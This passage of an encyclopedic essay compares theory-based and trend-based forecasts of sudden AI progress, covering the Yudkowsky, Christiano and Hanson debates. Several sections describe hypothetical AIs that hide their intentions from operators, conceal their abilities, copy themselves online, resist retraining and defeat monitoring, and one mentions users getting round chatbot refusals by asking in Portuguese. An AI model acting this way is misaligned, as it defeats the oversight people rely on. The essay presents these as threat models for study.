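# Theory versus trend extrapolation in forecasting sudden jumps in AI

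## The question, its terms and its history

Researchers who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what will happen as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level ability across most intellectual work. Some expect a sharp break, in which AI goes from modestly useful to overwhelmingly powerful in months, days or less. Others expect progress to stay near already measurable trends, although those trends may become very steep. The two camps also reason differently. Theory-first forecasters predict from a general model of how optimization or intelligence works, even where no trend shows the predicted event. Trend-first forecasters predict from measured trends and from how often comparable technologies have departed from their own trends.

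OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020) had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) as GPT-2 (2019), and it did better on a wide range of tasks. Suppose that developers repeat this step every few years and the results fall on a smooth curve. A trend-first forecaster extends the curve. A theory-first forecaster can accept every point on it and still expect one of the coming steps to break the trend by producing a system with a general ability to reason that its predecessors lacked. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the theory-first expectation in similar terms, saying that most of the hundredfold steps bring an incremental improvement and one of them conquers the world. More results from before the break would not show which forecaster is right, because both forecasts are consistent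 with them.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky held roughly these positions when they debated in September 2021. Both work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. According to a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, Christiano argued that GPT-3 was already essentially AGI technology, and that steadily adding computing power would increase its impact gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky argued that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that the discovery would probably surprise people and lead very quickly to systems able to save or destroy the world.

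### Discontinuities, jumps and kinks

A discontinuity is progress far above what the earlier trend predicted. Its size is the number of years of progress, at the old rate, that arrive at once. This measure comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of historical technologies by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Suppose the best machine of five years ago scored 600, on a trend of two units a year, and a new machine scores 800. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least ten years, large if it is at least a hundred, and robust if the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

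How far a development is ahead of trend depends heavily on which curve the analyst fits to past data. The nineteenth-century steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead in size if one fits exponential growth to the Royal Navy's largest warships, used as a stand-in for ships in general, but only 11 or 13 years ahead with a hyperbolic fit. The measure also fails for anything that starts from zero. The first scooter of a new brand represents infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters, which is true but uninformative. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* therefore treats first appearances separately and reserves the term "discontinuity" for breaks in progress already under way. This exclusion may beg the question for AGI, whose arrival will also be a first appearance. AI Impacts replies that an important new technology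 should also raise some broader quantity with a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

A discontinuity in this sense is a jump in level. A trend can also kink, which means that its slope changes without a jump in level. Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a jump. AI Impacts estimates that they put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of trend. Land speed records come closer to a pure kink. Measured against a single linear trend, they contain no jump of more than ten years, but their rate of increase went from a recent 1.8 miles per hour each year to 164 shortly after the first jet-propelled car. This result also depends on the fit, since treating the records as several separate straight lines gives four jumps of 12 to 25 years. Some events produce both a jump and a kink. In 1987 a new ceramic superconductor put the maximum superconducting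 temperature 140 years ahead of trend, and the rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

A kink, where the slope of a trend changes, is easy to miss at the time because the error from extending the old line starts small and grows large only later.

The word "discontinuous" is also ambiguous because people apply it to a technology, to its measured ability and to its effect on the world, and a break in one of these need not bring a break in the others. Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. He says it contained little new technology but still broke the trend in playing strength. Ability can also improve without an immediate economic effect, since even a car that drives itself perfectly does nothing for the economy until a regulator allows it on the road. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on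 the forum LessWrong, describes a world in which AI improves gradually but barely affects output until it is close to transformative, so economic statistics change suddenly even though the technology seems to advance slowly.

The choice of measure can have the same result. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts very low and triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it rises from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but in the year it rises from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. Anyone who later found the right scale would see that the growth rate had been constant throughout.

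### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If the first human-level system appears in January and a system that can outthink all of humanity is running by December, takeoff has lasted less than a year. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries.

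Christiano uses the word "slow" differently. His slow takeoff means that world output will complete a doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3 per cent a year. A four-year doubling requires about 19 per cent, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any worldwide growth people have lived through. Another LessWrong post, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, observes that the debate has since moved from whether progress will be fast or slow to whether it will be continuous or discontinuous. The new terms help, as long as readers understand that continuous progress can still be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, also from Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart differ very little in height but the slope is still dangerously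 steep.

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving the AI research that produces the next AI, so that progress feeds on itself. Suppose that AI ability, on some agreed scale, takes 12 months to double, and that the better AI then speeds up research enough for the next doubling to take 6 months, the one after that 3, and so on. After *t* months the level is

24 / (24 − *t*)

times the starting level: 2 at month 12, 4 at month 18, 8 at month 21. The infinite series of doublings fits inside two years. The formula has no jump in it anywhere before month 24, nor even a kink. Some physical limit would stop a real process before then, and whether each doubling would in fact come sooner than the last is itself in dispute.

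AI Impacts concedes that a feedback loop of recursive self-improvement would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the one before, but adds that sufficiently fast growth would look much like one to humans. Belief in recursive self-improvement therefore does not distinguish the two camps, as Christiano expects runaway growth too. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about what comes first, because he expects an earlier period in which AI is mediocre at improving AI but already transforms the world.

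### The inside view and the outside view

Much of the argument over method relies on a distinction from the psychology of planning. In the late 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they know that similar projects ran late. They explained that planners think about the particular case and neglect the distribution of outcomes in similar cases. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later called reasoning from the particular case the inside view and reasoning from the distribution the outside view.

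His own example came from the 1970s, when he belonged to a team in Israel that was writing a textbook for a high-school course on judgement and decision-making. He asked the members how much longer they would need, and their estimates centred on two years. He then asked the team's expert on curricula, whose estimate had been in line with the others, how comparable teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team took another eight years to finish the book.

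The comparable teams in this story are a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster judges similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. The base rate is how often an event occurred in that class, which here is the 40 per cent of teams that failed. The outside view works well for textbooks because most people would agree on which other projects count as similar.

There is no such agreement about AI. The base rate favours slow change if AI is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, but sudden change if it is an evolutionary step like the one from chimpanzees to humans, or an invention like the atomic bomb. Participants have long called trading such comparisons "reference class tennis", and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* criticises both men for doing some of it. The outside view doesn't determine which class a forecaster should pick. To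 defend a choice, a forecaster has to explain what makes AI resemble the members of the class, and that requires some theory of what AI is.

Theory-first forecasting tends to use the inside view and trend-first forecasting the outside view, but the two distinctions correspond only loosely. Yudkowsky constantly cites historical cases, and Christiano gives a causal reason to expect smoothness, which is that whoever can build an impressive thing could usually have built a slightly worse one a little earlier.

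### From Good to the MIRI conversations

The idea of a break in AI progress near human level is older than most AI research. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) opens with Good's paper.

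Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson held the first long public argument on the subject in late 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias. They mainly argued about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, which they called "foom". Hanson expected many inventors to transform the economy over decades or longer, as in earlier economic revolutions, and thought that the first human-like AIs would be uploaded human brains. Yudkowsky expected the whole process to take between a few hours and a few years. James Miller and Carl Shulman contributed guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky held a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to LessWrong's reference page, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, the transcript of the live debate, a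 summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky.

Ten years after the blog debate, a new version of the gradualist case appeared over two days in February 2018. On 23 February, AI Impacts published its page on the likelihood of a discontinuity around AGI, which found none of the arguments for one compelling. The next day, Katja Grace's *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) explained that she had begun collecting such arguments for the group because years of debate had changed few minds and much of the evidence had been shared only in private conversation. Christiano posted his essay "Takeoff Speeds" the same day. He adopted Hanson's conclusion but not his assumption about uploaded brains, and he held it less firmly than his role in the debate suggests, giving a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

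Yudkowsky answered the essay at length in a chatroom in September 2021. His reply was part of a series of conversations that ran through that autumn, which MIRI published in 2021 and 2022. Rob Bensinger edited the logs and posted them in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, though MIRI deliberately left them raw. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares spoke for MIRI. The outside participants were Christiano, Shulman, Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In December 2021, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky contributed a written defense of her method of forecasting AGI from comparisons with biology, which Yudkowsky had criticized in an essay. The exchanges below, from MIRI's list, bear most directly on takeoff and forecasting.

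| Dates in 2021 | Main participants | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Gains in AI capability |
| 14–15 September | Christiano, Yudkowsky | "Takeoff Speeds" |
| 20–21 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Styles of forecasting; computing power against new designs |
| 21–22 September | Shulman, Yudkowsky | Extrapolating trend lines; economic effects of AI |
| 22–24 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Whether early prototypes have little impact; concrete predictions |
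| 23 September – 2 October | Open discussion | Rules of thumb for forecasting technology |
| 19 October – 27 November | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term predictions; the evolution of human intelligence |

Ngo's exchange with Yudkowsky went furthest into how much weight theory deserves. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's summary of some of the logs, traces their disagreement to two abstractions, recursive self-improvement and consequentialism. Consequentialism here describes a mind that chooses actions by their predicted outcomes, not the ethical theory of that name. Yudkowsky held that both abstractions apply to the real world and help to predict what advanced AI will do. Ngo thought them wrong, or at least much messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed. The two also could not agree on what Yudkowsky had got wrong in 2008.

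## The case for reasoning from theory

Like Ngo, Hanson and Christiano doubted the two abstractions and wanted to know how anyone could check them. The usual way to check a theory is to see whether its predictions come true, but Yudkowsky thought this test too narrow. He holds that some explanations deserve trust because of how much they already explain, and that their main use is to rule things out.

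### Deep knowledge

In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky repeatedly called such explanations "deep" without fully defining the term, but his older essays suggest what he meant. Deep knowledge is a causal explanation short enough to remember, from which someone who forgot the facts could work them out again. It applies to new cases because it describes the process that produces the facts. A shallow pattern is only a record of the facts, such as a growth curve, or a resemblance between two things.

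Yudkowsky uses perpetual motion machines as one comparison. Someone who understands the conservation of energy can reject a design for one without studying the gears, but can't use that knowledge to predict which engine will sell best next year. He treats expected utility theory, the standard mathematics of rational choice, as knowledge of this kind. Deep knowledge about AI would likewise let someone rule out many possible futures, and many plans for making AI safe, without being able to predict which of the remaining futures will happen.

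Yudkowsky also argued from Einstein's example in "Einstein's Speed" (2008). He wrote that there are far too many possible laws of gravity for a few observations to identify the right one, so Einstein must have ruled out nearly all of them by reasoning from earlier physics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in the comments that Einstein had spent over a year on a wrong approach, and that his failure to fit Mercury's orbit helped him abandon it. The example therefore supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky wanted, because although reasoning ruled out a great many possibilities, Einstein still needed an observation to discover that he had gone wrong. Forecasters of superintelligence have no comparable observation yet.

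A reader can test supposed deep knowledge by checking whether the known cases follow from it without extra assumptions and whether it rules out much. This takes a lot of work, and anyone who hasn't done it has little more than Yudkowsky's word to rely on.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses Moore's law to illustrate the contrast. The law is the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every 18 months. Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a graph of computing power continued along the same line past the point where a thousand-dollar computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect. Engineers produce better chips, so the pace should depend on the engineers. In about 21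 hours, minds running a million times faster than human brains would experience as much time as passed between Socrates and Turing, and it would be odd if they still needed 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point in 1976 about the Phillips curve, an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which shifted once the Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to try to reduce unemployment.

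A short calculation shows what happens to Moore's law if the researchers run on the computers they design. Let *x* be the time that the researchers experience, and suppose that computer speed is *s* = e^*x*. For human researchers *x* keeps pace with the calendar, so speed grows exponentially. For researchers who run on the computers, experienced time passes at the rate *s*, which gives

d*x*/d*t* = e^*x*, and therefore *s* = 1 / (*c* − *t*),

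where *c* is a constant. Like the earlier formula for recursive self-improvement, this one reaches infinity in a finite time. Yudkowsky does not believe this as a quantitative forecast. He keeps only the conclusion that progress should run well ahead of the old trend, unless chips happen to become much harder to design just as AI takes over the work. Even this applies only to the part of the work that consists of thinking, since experiments and factories take time that faster thought does not remove.

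### Most of the technology, little of the impact

Christiano holds that a slightly worse version of a thing usually comes before it, and his "Takeoff Speeds" applies this rule to AI. He argues that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in a chat log, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that there will be a precursor, and said that people can nearly always find something that counts as one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their *Flyer*, but none that flew 80 per cent slower.

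Yudkowsky rejected the inference from a similar design to a similar effect. That inference conflates the share of the technology that a precursor contains, the cognitive ability this produces, and the effect of that ability on the world. A system with 19 of the 20 critical ideas has 95 per cent of the technology, but it may have much less than 95 per cent of the ability, as Go programs before AlphaGo did, and an even smaller share of the impact. Yudkowsky asked where to find the company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He asked the same about a cryptocurrency that lacked one of the ideas behind Bitcoin and carried a tenth as many transactions a year earlier.

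These cases show that the inference can fail, but not how often, and Yudkowsky chose them from markets in which the leader takes most of the business. In other markets, a product slightly behind the leader is worth nearly as much. Last year's processor, for example, can do most of what this year's can. Yudkowsky said he had trouble thinking of a clear case where a precursor with most of the technology had even a tenth of the impact, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary history of engineering. A forecaster still has to decide whether AGI will be more like Bitcoin or more like a processor, and Yudkowsky thinks human evolution answers that question.

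### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain technology that humans have but less than 10 per cent of the impact on their environment. Natural selection shaped the human brain for tasks such as chipping flint axes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. The same brain can also design nuclear power plants, which requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and other fields that no ancestor practised. Selection cannot have added these abilities one at a time, because it adds a few genes at a time and each must be useful when it appears. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can give access to a very large number of domains at once.

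Christiano had already replied to this argument in "Takeoff Speeds". He wrote that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution was not optimizing them to be useful. Optimization tends to change the property it targets gradually, while other properties can change very fast. Evolution's target was reproductive fitness, and the ability to build a technological civilization was a by-product. AI developers will aim directly at usefulness, so it should rise more smoothly.

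He also argued that the gap between chimpanzees and humans can give only limited support to the rival view, that intelligence is unusually prone to leaps. Suppose his story about evolution's target has a 50 per cent chance of being true if intelligence is an ordinary technology. If the story would by itself produce the gap, then an ordinary technology had at least a 50 per cent chance of producing it. The gap can therefore at most double the odds of the rival view, so someone who began with a probability of 20 per cent for that view should end no higher than about 33 per cent.

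Yudkowsky agreed with part of the reply in his logged discussion with Christiano. He said that because developers are aiming at generality and evolution was not, people should expect the path to generality to look at least somewhat different. GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned several games, were already more general than an animal at a similar stage of mental evolution, though in a shallow way. Training by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors, can absorb simple patterns much faster than evolution can encode them in genes.

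But Yudkowsky denied that evolution's different target explains away the leap from chimpanzees to humans. Whatever evolution was selecting for, human minds are close in design to chimpanzee minds, so small changes in a mind's design can produce such leaps. He also objected to assuming smooth progress by default. Christiano was in effect predicting that AI would gain abilities general enough to double the world economy in four years before it gained the core ability that generalizes as widely as human thought. Yudkowsky said that this was a specific claim about how results depend on effort, that it differed from the only case anyone has seen, and that it needed an argument.

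*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a later essay, splits Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been optimizing for cultural ability all along. The second is that people will continually optimize for whatever makes AI more capable. The essay compares species by their ability to accumulate culture, because nearly all intellectual work builds on what other people have learned, and because an early form of culture is much easier to describe than an early form of science. It then raises the question of whether some simple change would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If so, the next question is whether AI researchers could overlook a change of that kind for long.

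Yudkowsky's case depends heavily on this last possibility. A missing ingredient produces a large jump only if nearly everything else is in place when someone adds it. If researchers find the ingredient while their systems are small and weak, they get a small, weak system that can reason generally, and they improve it from there. The history of hominids is good evidence that such ingredients exist, but much weaker evidence about when researchers will find them.

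Another objection is that the analogy may not fit machine learning. In some versions of the argument, evolution produced human learning, which is much faster than evolution, and training will similarly produce something inside an AI that gains abilities much faster than training can add them. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the transition to fast human learning happened for reasons specific to evolution. If that is right, the human case still shows that fast cultural learning is possible, but it no longer gives a reason to expect a similar transition during training.

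### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The comparison with chimpanzees is a single example of a leap. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asks the more general question of how much more intelligent a mind becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment, and borrows the symbol *k* from nuclear physics for the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces.

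If *k* is below one, the process dies out. For example, suppose an amount of work *w* yields only log(*w*) in improvement. Reinvesting the gain yields log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first three terms are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. If *k* is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up a world economy that already grows exponentially. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. If *k* is far above one and an AI can reinvest quickly, without waiting for new chip factories, the result is an intelligence explosion.

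Each of these views has some historical support. A fixed chess program's rating rises only linearly as its computing power grows exponentially. Better software raised ratings much more. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700, and the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with roughly a fifth of the computing speed. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He does not think a forecaster should choose a favourite among these facts. They are all true, so a good causal model has to fit all of them, and they probably describe returns on different kinds of investment.

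His main evidence for high returns is again the human lineage. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. One might expect such a slowdown if each improvement in intelligence were much harder than the last. He calls this way of stating the comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and he notes that selection for intelligence was probably getting stronger over the period, which could hide diminishing returns. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because nobody exists to make the comparison on planets where intelligence was too hard to evolve.

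Another argument comes from brain size. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19 per cent. If extra thinking brought little benefit, or extra neurons added little thinking, evolution would shrink the brain to save energy. Instead, hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better mental algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total. This rules out models in which every gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, though Yudkowsky admits that it shows very little about how large the returns are.

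A sceptic can reply that the jump in human capability was a one-time gain that an AI can't repeat. Humans can talk and write, so knowledge accumulates across billions of people and many centuries, and crossing that threshold may explain most of the gap between what chimpanzees and humans have achieved. Yudkowsky takes this seriously but finds it unlikely that so young a species has already crossed all the important thresholds. People still can't, for example, copy skills directly from one brain to another, rewrite their own mental algorithms or expand onto new hardware. He thinks humans may be 1 per cent of the way past the communication threshold, though he grants that the first 1 per cent could have supplied most of the benefit. Growth records can't easily settle the question.

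He then considers a mind that climbs this curve by improving itself. A mind too weak to make improvements comparable to evolution's gets stuck, as all AI systems had when he wrote. One strong enough to make progress gets better at making more, and speeds up. He expects few minds to improve themselves slowly and steadily, and he expects any that do to be drifting towards the faster kind of improvement. He also expects the largest gains to come from better-designed minds, then from larger or faster ones, and the smallest from more copies of existing ones, since no number of chimpanzees can replace a human scientist. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's model of an economy of uploaded brains underestimated growth because it counted only additional copies. Hanson answered that one can leave a factor out of a formal model without thinking it negligible.

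The report never combines these considerations into a numerical estimate of *k*. Yudkowsky concedes that his model made only vague qualitative predictions, but says that the evidence all pointed in the same direction, "way up". That is enough to make an intelligence explosion a serious possibility, but it's a weak basis for confidence that one will happen. The hominid record shows how much improvement a given amount of natural selection produced, whereas an AI improving its own software faces a different problem with its own difficulties.

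### Thresholds in the environment

Even if an AI's abilities improve smoothly, their consequences may change suddenly. In his logged discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what its actions mean from its operators. It does not want to get caught, so it does nothing. An AI certain it can hide everything has no such reason to wait. This second AI may be only slightly more capable and arrive only two hours later, but operators who watched the first would have seen nothing alarming.

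Human institutions create thresholds too. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was not good enough to replace other methods, but its successor, AlphaFold 2, was good enough to start replacing them. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that neither had much effect outside the laboratory. People could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would not have helped.

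For this reason he expects no economic warning signs. Instead of the four-year doubling of output in Christiano's slow takeoff, he mainly expects growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI kills everyone in a few seconds. He argues that many forces push economic output back towards its trend, but that an AI that builds its own molecular machinery could leave the trend without being held back by any of them.

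This argument is a little strained because it requires a somewhat more capable AI to overcome, more or less at once, the obstacles that keep moderately capable AI from changing the world. Yudkowsky supposes that such an AI could get around them by manipulating officials or building things itself. That depends on how much intelligence can achieve without cooperation, materials or time, which the existence of thresholds does not settle.

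### The end without the path or the date

Yudkowsky is much more confident about where AI ends up than about how or when it gets there. This can be consistent, since the end is sometimes easier to predict than the route. For example, we can predict that a cup of coffee left on a table will cool to room temperature without being able to predict the path of a single molecule in it, because almost every path the molecules could take leads to the same end.

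Yudkowsky's position has the same structure. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* lists several ways an intelligence explosion could start, including a basic breakthrough by researchers, a population of self-modifying programs, or an unprecedented amount of computing power applied to existing methods. Once it starts, reaching superintelligence might take years or seconds. Yudkowsky thinks people probably cannot work out the date from what they know, and he criticizes Hanson's range for the economy's future doubling time as more precise than the evidence allows. In 2021 he sketched a detailed story for Christiano in which a company's AI redesigns itself, conceals its abilities and copies itself onto the internet, but he warned readers not to treat it as his forecast. He meant it as one of many possible counterexamples to the claim that gradual technology must have gradual effects.

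A theory of this kind makes few predictions that anyone can check early. Later in 2021, in a conversation about concrete bets, Yudkowsky told Christiano that he thought the future was mostly unpredictable, "with a few rare exceptions". Christiano replied that he expected to predict better in practically any category they could specify. Both statements can be true. Physicists trust the forecast about coffee because they have tested thermodynamics on a vast number of other systems, but Yudkowsky's claim that almost all paths lead to one outcome has no such record, so it is only as strong as the arguments that rule out other outcomes.

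### The 2025 book and the dispute over discontinuity

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the position its current form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can choose or inspect the goals these systems end up with. They expect a superintelligence to pursue strange goals that leave no room for people. Humanity would get only one attempt at making it safe, they argue, because nobody would survive a failure. They want governments to stop the race to build it and to ban owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

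Very little of this concerns takeoff speed. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, counts two sentences on fast takeoff in the book's introduction and no defence of it anywhere. She considers this a serious gap because if AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, researchers can study each system and apply what they learn to the next, so they have more than one attempt. She thinks the certainty of the book's title makes sense only if a radical discontinuity separates superintelligence from everything researchers can study beforehand. Collier reports that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of the review, denied that his arguments depend on fast takeoff.

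In a reply on LessWrong, Max Harms, a researcher who shares much of the book's outlook, pointed out that its fictional AI, Sable, cannot improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. He said the story was written this way to show that the book's case does not need an intelligence explosion. On the single attempt, he compared superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth, which engineers would have only one chance to deflect even though they already have spacecraft and relevant experience. He argued that earlier work on AI safety is likewise relevant but insufficient. He agreed that long, gradual practice on weaker systems would help, but called it practice on easier problems.

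In the comments, Clara Collier withdrew part of her objection, accepting that she had carelessly conflated fast takeoff, an intelligence explosion and discontinuity. She maintained that the story needs a sharp break between Sable and earlier systems. In the story, a company called Galvanic leaves Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and by morning Sable has a workable plan to escape. Another commenter replied that Sable's thoughts are not new in the story. The book says that models had been considering ways to avoid retraining since 2024, and Sable is the first one able to carry out such a plan. The same commenter thought the technical advances behind Sable were no larger than those behind recent real models. A third reader partly agreed with Collier, noting that Sable develops a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and also defeats its overseers' monitoring tools.

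Much of this disagreement disappears once one separates a jump in ability from a threshold in its consequences. Harms is right that there can be a single attempt even if ability grows without a jump. A general who receives one new soldier a day will eventually have enough for a coup, although no day's reinforcement was unusual. But a single attempt is certain to fail only if the lessons learned before the threshold also fail once it is crossed. As evidence that they would, the book gives cases in which safeguards did not carry over to new conditions. In 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and in 2024 users were still getting round the refusals by asking in Portuguese. Collier replied that supervision has also worked in many cases, and that calling an AI's abilities "deep" and the safeguards "shallow" assumes the conclusion.

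She also doubted that any particular level of intelligence is a threshold for taking over the world. The biologists she had spoken to were extremely sceptical that an AI could do the necessary bioengineering without many slow rounds of real experiments. If they are right, there may be a wide range of ability in which AI systems surpass human experts but still can't defeat humanity, and what people do while AI is in that range would affect the outcome. She thinks this gives people a reasonable chance of survival, though no guarantee, and that the book's title rules out any such chance.

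## The case for extrapolating trends and base rates

Collier's range of ability, in which AI surpasses human experts but can't defeat humanity, is useful only if AI spends some years in it. Christiano (2018) gives a general reason to expect this in *Takeoff speeds*. He expects an early period of mediocre but transformative AI. On the opposing view, weaker systems matter very little compared with the first real AGI, and economic growth goes from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period at 30 per cent in between.

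### Why a worse version comes first

The argument starts from Christiano's rule that a slightly worse version of a product usually comes first, because it is easier to build. If many groups want the product and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will build and sell that version first. Competitors then improve on it, and by the time anyone can build the full version, earlier products have taken most of the easy gains.

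Christiano considers a company that can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, somebody could almost certainly have justified spending $5 billion on an AI that merely transformed the world, because it would have earned six months of enormous profits. He applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. If some system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then a system built years earlier could have done it in a month and would have reached superintelligence first.

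Large jumps are still possible where people have neglected something obvious. A company with no sales department might go from selling almost nothing to selling millions of units as soon as it created one, but only if its chief executive had ignored profit for years. Christiano thinks competition makes such oversights rare. He expects developers to pursue even general reasoning early, and to accept slower or more expensive systems to get it, so the first AI with general reasoning should be weaker than a person. In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first such AI would be this weak, but he didn't think this led to a slow takeoff, because developers could give the same system a hundred times more computing power, and this need not take years.

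Christiano also expects no jump when AI overtakes human researchers. Suppose people contribute one unit of progress a year, and AI contributes a tenth of a unit in the first year and doubles its contribution every year after that. The totals for the first six years are 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and 4.2 units, and AI passes the humans between the fourth and fifth years. Annual growth in the total rises from 9 to 62 per cent over the period, a large acceleration, but the total never jumps. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano estimates that AI will take about a year to double its impact at that point, and he asks why it would overtake people only once it could double its capability in ten seconds.

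Yudkowsky replied that he did not know what to put on the vertical axis of such a graph. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve at fixed spending. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important.

He also doubted that developers could sell the worse version. He thought regulation blocked small improvements, so that only inventions clever enough to get round the rules could succeed. An electronic currency 10 per cent better than its predecessors would have been illegal, he argued, so someone had to invent Bitcoin. He thought regulation also held back better aircraft, medicines and houses. Christiano replied that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment, among other things. Some governments might block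 all of these, but he thought it unlikely that every government would. His argument depends only on a few large markets staying open, which seems the safer assumption, although a few markets may not be enough to double world output.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion from economic history in "Economics of the Singularity" (2008). He divides the human past into growth modes, long periods in which the economy grew at a roughly steady rate. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, 900 years under farming, and 15 years under industry. Farming made growth nearly 300 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. Another speedup of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

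This is an outside-view forecast of extremely fast growth, but Hanson is a gradualist because of his account of where that growth comes from. He argued in the 2008 debate that most progress consists of many small innovations, spread across many firms and useful mainly in combination, so he did not expect one project to outgrow everyone else. Moore's law shows how separate innovations can add up to a smooth trend. The chip designer Jim Keller has described it as a series of S-shaped curves, in which each technique for shrinking transistors works over a range of sizes and then engineers have to find another.

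The growth modes provide only two transitions, a very small reference class, and the figures for early periods depend on rough population estimates. Christiano shares Hanson's conclusion but disagrees with many of his more detailed claims, such as that intelligence consists of many messy parts. He thinks these claims distract from the strongest argument, which is that competitors will find a worse version first.

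### Where the argument applies

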